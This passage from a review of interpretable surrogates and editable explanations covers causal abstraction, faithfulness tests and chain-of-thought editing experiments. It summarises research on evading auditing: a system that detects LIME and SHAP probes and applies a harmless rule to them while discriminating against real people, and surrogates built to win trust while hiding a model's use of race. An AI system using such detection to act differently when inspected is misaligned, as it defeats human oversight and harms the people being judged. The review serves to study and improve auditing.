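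The second edit reduced the model's accuracy on the available data by 0.0004. The edit may still have been right, because doctors had already treated the patients in the data, so the data couldn't show what would have happened without that treatment. This is a good reason to let experts edit models, but it also means that the usual accuracy score can't be used to tell good edits from bad ones.

The medical examples are demonstrations by physicians on the research team, and the paper doesn't compare patients' outcomes with and without the edits. Wang and colleagues also had seven data scientists try the tool on a loan model. All seven gave it the highest rating for enjoyment, but they disagreed about what to change. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five participants thought this made sense, since these applicants might have little experience with loans, but two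 of the five removed the pattern anyway. One didn't want people to be penalised for having no debt, and the other worried that the tool would let anyone add whatever relationship they wanted.

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested editing more directly. Fifty people played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together, with an AI teammate. For most participants, the teammate followed a small decision tree. One group could edit the tree between rounds, for example by adding a question or changing an action. Another group could only look at it, and a third had the same teammate but never saw the tree. A fourth group's teammate retrained itself between rounds, and a fifth group played with a neural network. The tree was again the system itself, not a surrogate, because the researchers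 had trained it directly to play.

In a kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the tree got better results than people who could only look at it, and their results improved from round to round. People who could see the tree but not edit it did not do measurably better than people who couldn't see it. In a kitchen where the players had to pass each other ingredients, editing brought no significant improvement, and the network was a better teammate than any of the trees.

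The study had only ten people in each group. The network started with an advantage, scoring an average of 295 in simulations of the optional-cooperation kitchen, compared with 171 for the tree. Participants differed in how well they could use the editor, and those who already knew decision trees improved more. Still, the result supports the idea that people benefit from being able to change a model, not just from seeing how it works.

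### Should the simple model replace the black box?

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a decision deeply affects someone's life, the model making it should normally be simple enough to understand. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the user may not know which. People who want to fix a mistake then have two models to check.

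A simple model that predicts a system's outputs well may still use different features from the system itself. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have depended on race only through features correlated with it, such as age and criminal history. If so, deleting race from the fitted model would remove a feature that COMPAS never used.

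Rudin thinks simple models are often as accurate as complex ones, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. She reports that a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. In her work on New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1%, and being able to understand the models helped her team find errors in the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats her proposal that people should use a black box for such decisions only after proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

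Rudin's argument is strong for loans, bail and many medical risk scores. It doesn't apply to open-ended language tasks, because no known simple model can draft a contract, answer questions about it and then translate it as well as a large language model can. Her claim is also strongest for data in tables with meaningful columns, and a request in ordinary English doesn't have that form. For images, she argues more cautiously that developers can build some interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. Concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts first and use them to reach an answer, are one attempt at this. But a company that uses a language model to score loan applications can't argue that no simple model would do as well, since one might do that job just as well.

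Language models can also write the simple models. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a language model writes a decision tree in words for playing Overcooked with a partner. One part of the tree infers what the partner is doing, and another chooses the AI's action. A second prompt turns the tree into a Python function, and the language model revises the tree using earlier attempts and their scores. The spreadsheet tool divides the work in a similar way. Such a readable tree can replace the language model only within the task it was written for. The same few actions recur in Overcooked, but someone who asks for something different each time would need a new tree for every request.

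## How can one test whether a surrogate is faithful?

A surrogate for a system that stays in use has to match that system as well as perform well, whereas a simple model that replaces the system only has to perform well. Some ways of checking the match are much stricter than others.

The weakest test is output agreement, which Craven and Shavlik measured for their trees. A stricter test uses new kinds of input, unlike the ones that went into building the surrogate. The strictest is agreement under intervention. The tester changes one part of the surrogate, makes the matching change in the system, and checks whether the results still match. (Round-trip stability is a test of write-back, so it doesn't belong in this ranking.)

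### A lender that ignores home ownership

Suppose a lender's system approves everyone with a high income and uses no other information. Someone studies its decisions and comes up with the surrogate "approve home owners". The lender has 100 applicants:

| | Owns a home | Rents |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 47 | 3 |
| Low income | 2 | 48 |

The system approves the 50 people in the top row, and the surrogate approves the 49 who own a home. They differ only on the three well-paid tenants and the two low-income owners, so their output agreement is 95%.

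Testing the surrogate on new kinds of applicant might expose the mistake, but only if income and home ownership happen to be less closely linked among them. If the lender opens a branch in a city where most well-paid people rent, the surrogate will wrongly predict many rejections. If the new branch is in a town much like the old one, agreement will stay near 95%.

An intervention breaks that link. The tester switches home ownership on all 100 applications and leaves income unchanged. The surrogate predicts that all 100 decisions will change, but none does. Agreement falls from 95% to 5%, and the five matches are the cases that the surrogate originally got wrong. Explanation methods in engineering often struggle with highly correlated inputs, according to Palar and colleagues.

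A surrogate meant for control has to pass this last test, because editing a surrogate is itself an intervention. Someone who removes the surrogate's rule about home ownership expects more tenants to get loans, but the lender's system never used that rule, so nothing changes. The same surrogate would be fine for estimating how many loans the lender will approve next month, because it predicts 49 approvals per 100 applicants and the true number is 50.

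Running the edited surrogate in place of the system would put the edit into effect, along with the surrogate's mistakes. A lender who added an age limit to this surrogate and ran it would also start rejecting well-paid tenants, which nobody had asked for.

### How a developer can make a surrogate mislead

Changing inputs can produce cases that almost never occur in practice, such as an applicant with no income and three houses. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining individual decisions, both rely on altered copies of an input, many of which look unlike any real record. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer can exploit this.

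The researchers trained a detector to tell real records from altered copies and built a system around it. The system applies a discriminatory rule, such as one that depends only on race, to records that look real and a harmless rule to records that look artificial. Real people therefore get discriminatory decisions, while LIME and SHAP collect most of their data from the harmless rule. When the researchers tried this on real data, including the criminal records behind the debate about COMPAS, LIME and SHAP gave harmless-looking explanations of heavily biased systems.

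LIME's own error measure wouldn't give much warning, because LIME calculates it on the same artificial copies. An auditor might still expose the discrimination by taking a real record and changing only the person's race. The altered record still looks real, so the detector would probably pass it on to the discriminatory rule. Interventions like this are more informative when the altered case could plausibly occur.

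### Testing the steps in between

Changing inputs can show which inputs matter, but many surrogates also describe intermediate steps, which users may want to edit. Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its surrogate first calculates $S = a + b$, then adds $c$ to $S$.

The network might instead add $b$ and $c$ first. Both methods give the same answer for every input, so no test that changes only the inputs can tell them apart. But if a user edits the surrogate to double $S$ before adding $c$, the same edit can't be made to a network that adds $b$ and $c$ first, because that network never computes $S$.

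An interchange intervention can distinguish the two methods. The tester takes the value of an intermediate step for one input and puts it into the calculation for another. For example, the first input might be 1, 2, 3 and the second 4, 5, 9. In the surrogate, $S$ is 9 for the second input. Putting this value of $S$ into the calculation for the first input gives 9 + 3 = 12.

The tester then does the same in the network, where researchers often call the procedure activation patching. They choose the neurons that supposedly hold $S$, run the network on 4, 5, 9 and record those neurons' activations (their numerical values). Then they run the network on 1, 2, 3, overwrite the same neurons with the recorded values, and let the network finish. The answer is a clue to what the neurons held:

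- **12** matches the surrogate, so the neurons probably held $a + b$.
- **15** suggests that they held $b + c$, since 5 + 9 = 14 and the network then added 1.
- **18** suggests that they held the whole answer for the second input.
- **6** suggests that they held nothing the network uses for this answer.

The results for a single pair of inputs can match by chance. A network that adds $b$ and $c$ first will still give the surrogate's answer if $a$ and $c$ change by the same amount between the two inputs. This happens in 6.7% of pairs if all the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9. Testers therefore try many pairs and report the share that match, called the interchange intervention accuracy. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, count a pair only if the results match for every variable in the simple program.

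### Causal abstraction

The formal theory behind this test is causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and others developed for neural networks. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the general version. The theory compares a detailed system with a simpler, "high-level" program. This literature doesn't use the term "surrogate process", but the program plays the part of the surrogate. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the central condition as

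$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

- $\mathcal{L}$ is the low-level system, such as a network, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the surrogate.
- $i$ is an intervention on the network, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network with that change.
- $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the surrogate.
- "Run" means carrying out the calculation and recording the value of every variable.
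- $\tau$ translates the network's state into the surrogate's terms.

On the left, the tester intervenes on the network and then translates the result. On the right, they translate the intervention and then apply it to the surrogate. The condition holds if both routes give the same result for every intervention the test covers. In the addition example, $i$ overwrites some activations, $\omega(i)$ sets $S$ to 9, and $\tau$ reads the sum and the final answer from the network. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the surrogate is an exact abstraction of the network if the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, and an approximate one if it is lower.

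Control also requires knowing which part of the system to change. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under intervention doesn't by itself show where the network represents each surrogate variable. Constructive abstraction, a stricter version of the theory, gives each surrogate variable its own group of network variables.

Trained networks often aren't organised so neatly. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. An obvious program would check each pair and then compare the two results. In an earlier study, Geiger and others couldn't find groups of neurons that corresponded to these steps. They did find the steps after rotating the space of activations, so that each variable could be a combination of many neurons. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts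 the rotation until interchange interventions on the network give the results that the program predicts.

### Can any network pass?

Distributed alignment search is open to a serious objection because it trains the translation to pass the test. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the translation can be any reversible function, practically any network can be matched to any program that does the same task. The main assumptions are that the network does the task correctly, that each layer preserves all information about the input, and that each layer can still lead to any possible output.

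Roughly speaking, if the activations still contain the whole input, a flexible enough translation can recover the input, calculate the program's answer and set the activations so that the network produces that answer. The tester then credits the network with a computation that the translation performed.

The experiments suggest that this is also a problem in practice. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the language model has to continue with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Using flexible translations, they still got 100% interchange intervention accuracy, which by this measure made the models perfectly faithful to a program for solving the task.

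One reply is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. In the same experiments, linear translations came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model, which could do the task. This result looks much more sensible, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear translations because of it. The restriction could also hide real structure, because some small networks store information non-linearly.

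A better reply is to test the translation on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible translation did badly on the new names. In a response that builds on this result, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network "implements" a program in a minimal sense even if the match depends on a contorted translation, because the translation would in principle let someone control the network. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, since a good explanation should help predict what the network will do in new situations. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which steps found with linear translations helped predict how models would handle variations on a task. One variation on a task about price ranges would be to state the price in Turkish lira.

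This second reply matters even more for surrogates that people edit. Users often edit a surrogate to make the system do something it hasn't done before, and a translation that works only on the tested cases may fail for that new behavior.

Linear translations can be misleading too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented rule that makes verbs singular after "man" and plural after "woman", as in "the woman are". An ordinary English language model doesn't follow this rule, and adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections doesn't change the model's behaviour. But a linear translation can combine this neuron with the direction in the activations that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, and treat the combination as a single variable. Swapping this variable between a sentence about a man and one about a woman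 can then change the verb, as if the model followed the invented rule.

The researchers also found false matches of this kind in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that agreement under intervention is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The combined variable does let someone change the verb. But a user who deleted the invented rule from a surrogate would be correcting something the model never did, like the user who deletes the lender's rule about home ownership.

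### What an average score can hide

A surrogate can also be faithful for some inputs and not for others. Li and colleagues trained a small language model to decide whether statements of the form "(A and B) or C" are true. They found a place in the network that seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 78%. This overall figure does not show that the match was fairly good for all inputs.

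The errors had a clear pattern. If A and B aren't both true, the answer depends only on C, so a part of the network that tracks only C can look as if it holds the whole answer. Interchange interventions worked well within this group of inputs but failed when it was mixed with inputs where A and B were both true. The surrogate needed another variable for "A and B".

Li and colleagues found this pattern by linking two inputs whenever interchange interventions worked in both directions, then looking for groups in which about 98% of the pairs were linked. They also trained a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. They designed the method for researchers, but a similar classifier could warn users when an edit is unlikely to have the effect they expect.

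### What current benchmarks test

The May 2026 audit by Vishwarupe and colleagues suggests that standard benchmarks are far from testing any of this. The coders rated the original eleven benchmarks and five more: HELM, RewardBench, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and SafetyBench. To score 2 on process control, a benchmark had to test explicitly whether the user can "influence, inspect, constrain, or redirect" how the model reaches an outcome. None of the 16 did, and τ-bench remained the only one to score above 0. All 16 scored 0 on testing whether a system helps users check its output.

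Chain of thought is central to MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, but it didn't count towards either score. Neither benchmark lets users steer the written reasoning or tests whether it helps anyone check the answer.

The two coders agreed closely (kappa = 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the researchers chose the original benchmarks for their relevance to the paper's argument rather than for complete coverage, so the audit may have missed a specialised benchmark that does test process control.

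Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested the models themselves. In one condition, they told the models to propose a plan and let the user confirm or change it before the model answered. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 1.5 out of 2 for process control in this condition. Llama 4 Scout scored 0 in all 60 of its transcripts, including those with other instructions. So whether a user gets a plan to edit can depend on the model as well as the software around it.

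Even a benchmark that scored 2 for process control might not test faithfulness. It could reward a system for offering an editable list of steps without checking that editing a step changes the system's behavior to match.

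## What is gained and lost when a surrogate is made easier to understand?

A surrogate could pass every test of faithfulness and still be too long for anyone to read. Shortening it means leaving out conditions, and one of those may decide a particular case.

### Three trees for one system

Suppose an insurer's neural network sorts travel claims into those it pays at once and those it refers to staff. Someone fits three decision trees of different sizes to the network's decisions on 1,000 claims. The numbers in this example are invented.

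| Size of tree | Questions in the tree | Time to read it all | Most questions for one claim | Claims with the same answer as the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 leaves | 2 | 20 seconds | 2 | 820 |
| 7 leaves | 6 | 1 minute | 3 | 930 |
| 31 leaves | 30 | 5 minutes | 5 | 980 |

A leaf is an answer at the end of a branch. The table is based on the assumptions that each question takes ten seconds and that the branches are about equally long.

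The smallest tree refers claims for more than €500 that have no receipt and pays everything else. It agrees with the network on 82% of claims. But the network also refers every claim from the first week of a policy, including 80 that the tree would pay. An employee who wants to relax this first-week rule won't find it in the tree.

The seven-leaf tree is large enough to include a question about the age of the policy. Its four extra questions correct 110 answers, an average of 27.5 each. Going from 7 leaves to 31 adds another 24 questions but corrects only 50 more answers, about two each. The larger tree adds little work for someone checking a single claim, who would answer at most five questions instead of three. But someone editing a rule has to find every branch where it appears, which may mean reading all 30 questions. A complexity penalty like LIME's limits the length in advance, regardless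 of what the user wants to change.

### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

A simple explanation can lack soundness or completeness, terms used in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013). Soundness is how far each part of the explanation is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"). Completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes ("the whole truth").

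The summary "The network refers large claims without a receipt" is sound but incomplete. Adding "The network pays all other claims" would make it unsound, because of the first-week rule. A decision tree gives an answer for every case, so leaving out a condition usually makes its answer false for some cases. A list of rules can avoid this by ending with "this summary doesn't cover other cases". The list would be no more complete than the tree, but readers would know which cases it doesn't cover.

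People may not notice such gaps on their own. *New theory on explanatory completeness*, a summary of a theory and five studies by Joanna Korman and a co-author, proposes that people see an explanation as complete when it forms a single integrated model of causes and effects. If so, a short tree whose parts all connect could seem complete however many conditions it leaves out.

### A music recommender explained in four ways

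Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness and completeness separately, using a music recommender they had built. Each of the 17 participants named five artists. The recommender found the 15 most similar people among about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm and picked 20 other artists those people often played. It then chose up to eight songs by these artists, using 100 decision trees that voted on whether the participant would like each song.

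Participants listened to the songs and read explanations on paper. The soundest explanations showed some of the actual trees. Less sound ones showed a single tree fitted to the combined predictions of all 100 trees, and the least sound showed a fitted tree with only one question, for example about loudness. Both fitted trees are surrogate models, made with a variation of Craven and Shavlik's technique. The researchers varied completeness by showing 5, 10 or 15 of the similar listeners, and by including or leaving out the program's confidence and a flow chart of the whole process.

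They scored understanding by subtracting each person's incorrect statements about the program from the correct ones.

| Explanation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Three of the four best scores for understanding, and the most trust |
| Sound but incomplete | Some of the worst scores, and more requests for clarification |
| Medium on both | Most scores near the bottom |
| Complete but unsound | Second-best average score and the best ratio of perceived benefit to effort, but the three lowest trust ratings |

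People seemed to need the overview to make sense of the details, although the researchers had expected the medium version to do best and the fullest one to overwhelm people. A participant who saw only the one-question tree couldn't understand why the program kept coming back to loudness. It only appeared to do so because the explanation had left out everything else.

All participants had a full list of the information the program used, yet each of them assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. One person read the list several times and then asked whether the program used the lyrics.

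The study had only four or five people per group, so it can't show how large these effects are, and Kulesza and colleagues describe it as qualitative. But it gives a reason to doubt that the shortest explanation is the easiest to understand.

### Correcting a classifier through its explanation

Participants in the music study couldn't edit anything. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested an explanation that people could also use to make corrections. Their program, EluciDebug, sorts messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder based on how common each word is in each folder and how many messages each folder contains. The explanation shows both factors. It describes the actual model, so it isn't a surrogate.

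Users can add and remove words, or drag a bar to make a word count more towards one topic. The program estimates the probability of word $w$ in folder $c$ as

$$\Pr(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

- $F_{wc}$ is how often the word appears in the messages that the user has already put in that folder.
- $p_{wc}$ is an extra count, usually 1, which prevents a probability of zero.
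- The sums run over all the words that the program knows.

Dragging a bar up increases $p_{wc}$, as if the word had appeared in the folder more often. As the user files more messages, $F_{wc}$ grows, so the program raises $p_{wc}$ in proportion to keep the user's correction from gradually losing its effect.

The researchers gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. Forty had the explanations and editing tools, while the other 37 could only file messages in the right folder. The program started with five messages in each folder.

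People with the explanations scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the program worked, compared with 10.4 for the others. Their programs were also more accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.85 against 0.77. (F1 combines the share of a program's positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) They did this after filing an average of 47 messages, while the others filed 182.

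The difference in understanding probably overstates how much the explanations helped, because people who saw them also had a sheet showing the important words during the test, and the others didn't. The explanation also taught one of its two points poorly. On questions about the size of the folders, people who had seen the explanation scored 1.8 out of 8 and the others 0.6, and most people in both groups got none of these questions right.

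The program started with only ten words, partly to keep the explanation short. This simplified the system, so that a short explanation could still be sound and complete. But it also limited accuracy. When the researchers rebuilt the programs with every word from the filed messages, those based on messages filed by people without explanations had an F1 score of 0.94, up from 0.77. Those based on messages filed by people with explanations had a score of 0.87. A simple, editable model was therefore better when there were few labelled examples, and worse when people had the time and material to label many.

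### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

A perfectly accurate explanation can also distract people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices using a simple formula. The formula used either two features or eight, and people saw either its predictions alone or its weights as well. For ordinary apartments, the rounded predictions were the same in every version, so only the presentation differed.

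People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions significantly more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature formula followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped them, since its estimates for ordinary apartments were more accurate than their own.

One of the last apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

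Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the formula, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, the researchers warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The difference disappeared for them but remained for those who got no warning. The harm therefore seems to come from how and when people see the details, which designers can change.

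The participants were online workers doing one kind of task, and none of them could change the formula. Editing might go better, because someone who opens an editor when something has gone wrong is more like the researchers than the participants. The researchers invented the strange apartment by reading the weights and looking for a case where they would lead to a bad prediction, while the participants were trying to estimate a price.

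### Surrogates that win trust they don't deserve

Whoever simplifies a system chooses what to leave out, and that choice can be dishonest. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) asked 47 law students which factors a model should use to predict whether a defendant would be a risk on bail. The students most wanted it to use previous time in jail and missed court dates, and they objected most to race and gender.

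The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features that students wanted. They fitted three surrogates to it and showed each of 41 students either the model or one of the surrogates.

| What students saw | Agreement with the model | Share who trusted the model enough to deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
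| Surrogate with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between 10% and 70% is hard to attribute to chance. The students judged the model by the features they saw, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

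The misleading surrogates agreed with the model so often because other features carry much of the same information as race and gender, just as home ownership stood in for income in the lender's surrogate. A court that wanted to stop the model from using race would find no use of race to edit in the surrogate that students trusted most.

People might also be satisfied with controls that do nothing. *The illusion of control* (2018), by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, found that settings for ordering posts in a social media feed could make users more satisfied even when the settings had no effect. But *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), by Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, later found a much smaller effect. On a related question, *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which having a choice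 rarely made participants feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it actually improved their chances.

Fake controls probably fool people less than the 2018 result suggested. Still, users' satisfaction is poor evidence that an editable surrogate works. A better study would give some participants an editor whose changes never reach the system, and check whether they get worse results than participants whose editor works.

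### When a short account is enough

A full account can get in the way when people have only one decision to make. The Psychonomic Society's *A little explanation goes a long way (and further than facts)* describes an example from health advice in which 66% of people given a short explanation said they would replace the last few days of their antibiotics if they lost them, compared with fewer than 50% in two groups without it. These figures show only what people said they would do, but they suggest that a well-chosen explanation can be more useful than a longer list of facts.

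The same can hold for an edit. Suppose an employee of the insurer wants to raise the €500 limit to €800. They need to know every place where the network uses the size of the claim, but they don't need to know the rest unless it interacts with the limit. A surrogate for this edit should therefore describe one decision completely, even if it describes very little of the system.

It's easy to misjudge what belongs to that one decision. If the network applies a separate €500 limit to claims for lost luggage and the surrogate leaves this out, the edit will affect some claims but not others. The fictional SQLucid user who corrected the dates in only half of her query had the same problem.

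### Is the trade-off a law?

In the narrow sense of matching the network on a given set of cases, the best seven-leaf tree must do at least as well as the best three-leaf tree, because anyone can turn a three-leaf tree into a seven-leaf tree by adding questions that don't change the answer.

But the longer tree may not match the insurer's network any better. If the network used only the size of the claim and the receipt, a tree with three leaves would match it perfectly. How much accuracy a short account loses depends on the system. Palar and colleagues write that modelling a complex system "inevitably" means balancing abstraction against fidelity, and they define such systems by the way their many parts interact. These interactions make the trade-off worse, because a condition that seems unimportant by itself may change the effect of several others.

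Length isn't a perfect measure of difficulty. In the music study, people understood the longest explanation best. Better terms can also shorten an account without making it less accurate, as when one question about "the first week of the policy" replaces several about dates. A designer should therefore choose the level of description before cutting anything. A tool like Liu and colleagues' has less freedom to choose its terms, because each of its steps must also work as a command to the model.

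The task also matters. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) distinguishes "small-world" problems, where people know the options and the possible outcomes, from "large-world" problems, where they don't. In the paper's example, a hiker at a fork follows an AI's correct advice about which path is shorter. But the path has no trees for shelter, a storm gets worse, and the hiker slips and is injured.

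Benk and Sokol criticize research that asks only whether people trust an AI the right amount, but their hiking example also shows why simplifying is risky. A surrogate that mentioned only distance would have described the AI's choice perfectly but left out what the hiker most needed to consider. Someone can work out in advance which conditions matter for raising an insurance limit, but nobody can be sure which details are safe to omit when people are still discovering what they want.

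### Showing the detail only when someone needs it

One compromise is to show a short account first and let people open the rest. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, though they didn't test this. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore different explanations of their biased bail model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it, which is encouraging but very weak evidence, because the sample was so small and there was no comparison group.

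Detail on demand only helps people who suspect something and ask. The law students, for example, already had strong views about race. In the music study, half of the people who referred to the flow chart described the selection process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet, but few people used it. The people who most need to know about a missing condition may be the ones who don't ask, because they find the short account convincing.

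The insurer's software could run both the three-leaf tree and the network on every claim and add a warning whenever they disagree. With the invented numbers, an employee would see the short account alone for 820 claims and with a warning for the other 180. This resembles the warning about unusual apartments, which did help people. The check wouldn't catch cases where the tree reaches the same answer as the network for a different reason.

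None of the four experiments on explanations (the music recommender, the message folders, the apartments and the bail model) used a language model. *From Review to Reuse* is the closest recent evidence, but it compared two layouts of an agent's run, a chat and a workflow, rather than two levels of detail. A language model can write the same account at almost any length, so researchers could test the effect of detail directly. They could plant a fault in an agent's run, describe the run in 3, 7 or 31 steps, and measure how many people find and fix the fault.

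## Can a model's written reasoning serve as its surrogate process?

Many language models write out a chain of thought, step by step and in ordinary language, before they answer. A user who spots a wrong assumption in it could in principle change that assumption and let the model continue from there. The spreadsheet tool has to reconstruct readable steps from code, whereas these models write the steps themselves.

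Written reasoning still doesn't fit the definition of a surrogate process, because nobody derives it separately. A language model produces text one token at a time, using what it has already written as part of the input for the next token, so the reasoning is part of the computation. Editing it is closer to switching prompts in PromptPaint than to editing pseudocode, since the user changes the actual process as it runs.

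This makes write-back simple, because the edited text goes straight into the rest of the computation. But the text may not fully describe the computation it is part of. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a tool that splits a network's activations into separate concepts. In five open models, they found the concepts that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Removing these concepts made the model's answer less likely. Yet a case study showed that the written reasoning didn't always mention them, and a user can't edit a consideration that isn't in the text.

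Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that writing out reasoning steps lets people inspect them, but doesn't ensure that each step follows from the last or that the answer depends on them.

### Raw reasoning and summaries

The reasoning summaries in some products are separate and simple, but users can't edit them. Someone with the right software can edit raw reasoning, but it is neither separate nor simple. A company could turn its summaries into surrogate processes by adding write-back, which would have to translate an edit to one sentence of the summary into changes to a much longer text.

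Editing raw reasoning is mostly limited to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) wanted to include closed models in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, but the companies' programming interfaces didn't let them insert text partway through the reasoning. Much of the evidence on editing therefore comes from fairly small models.

### How to test an edit

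Suppose a model working out the cost of petrol for a trip writes, "The distance is 300 km. The car needs 1 litre per 10 km, so that is 30 litres. At €2 a litre, the trip costs €60." A tester changes 300 to 400, deletes the sentences after it and lets the model continue. If the model answers €80, the edit worked. If it still answers €60, it may have taken the distance from the original question instead.

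Editing the text might also change the answer even when the meaning stays the same. The tester therefore makes another edit that keeps the meaning, such as writing "three hundred" for "300", and compares the results of the two edits. Only the difference between them shows the effect of the new distance.

The tester also has to decide what to do with the later steps. If they stay, the text contains both the statement that the distance is 400 km and the statement that the car needs 30 litres, and the model may simply use the second.

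### Models that undo the edit

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had already solved. They changed each model's reasoning at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, removed what came after, and had the model continue from there eight times.

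Some of the changes were misleading, such as a wrong step or an invented fact. Others added noise, such as random letters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Two kept the reasoning correct. One of these added a step written by another model, and the other paraphrased everything up to that point.

In most cases, the models still got the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts. Larger models were generally more robust, and early changes did more damage than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even when the researchers inserted five wrong steps, letting the model reason between them.

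The models often recovered by expressing doubt. After an invented rule about multiplying by nine, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. This share rose sharply after most changes and fell back to normal within about five sentences.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Only about 8% of the sentences that followed expressed doubt, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, even though the meaning was the same. The paraphrase had apparently removed the hesitant phrases, and the models continued in the same confident style. Paraphrasing is therefore a poor neutral baseline for comparing other edits. For the same reason, software that tidies a model's reasoning before returning it to the model could make the answers worse.

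### Changing a fact but not the plan

An edit can also fail because the rest of the reasoning contradicts it. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) studied agents that had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. Messages sometimes announced that a file's lock had changed without giving its new state, so the agent had to work out the state from earlier events.

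The agents needed their reasoning for this task. Without it, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked file, compared with between 1.4% and 2.3% when it could reason. For Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, reasoning lowered the rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

The researchers then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one particular file was locked. With their own reasoning, the agents never moved the file when it was locked. But when the researchers replaced that reasoning with the text written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. This was about as often as they moved it when it really was unlocked. So replacing the whole text could redirect the agent even against the evidence in its own history. (When the lock had changed since the start, this still worked for Qwen3-8B, but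 it made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B.)

A user would be more likely to correct one fact. To imitate this, the researchers changed only the reasoning's explicit statements about the file's lock, for example from "locked" to "unlocked". For comparison, they put the original words in capitals, which kept the meaning and had almost no effect.

Changing "locked" to "unlocked" made the command to move the file more likely. For Qwen3-8B, the increase in the command's log probability was 28% of the effect of replacing all the reasoning, and for Qwen3.5-9B it was 23%. These percentages make the effect look larger than it was. For Qwen3-8B, the log probability rose by 4.2 from around −29, so the probability stayed close to zero. No edit of this kind led either agent to move the file.

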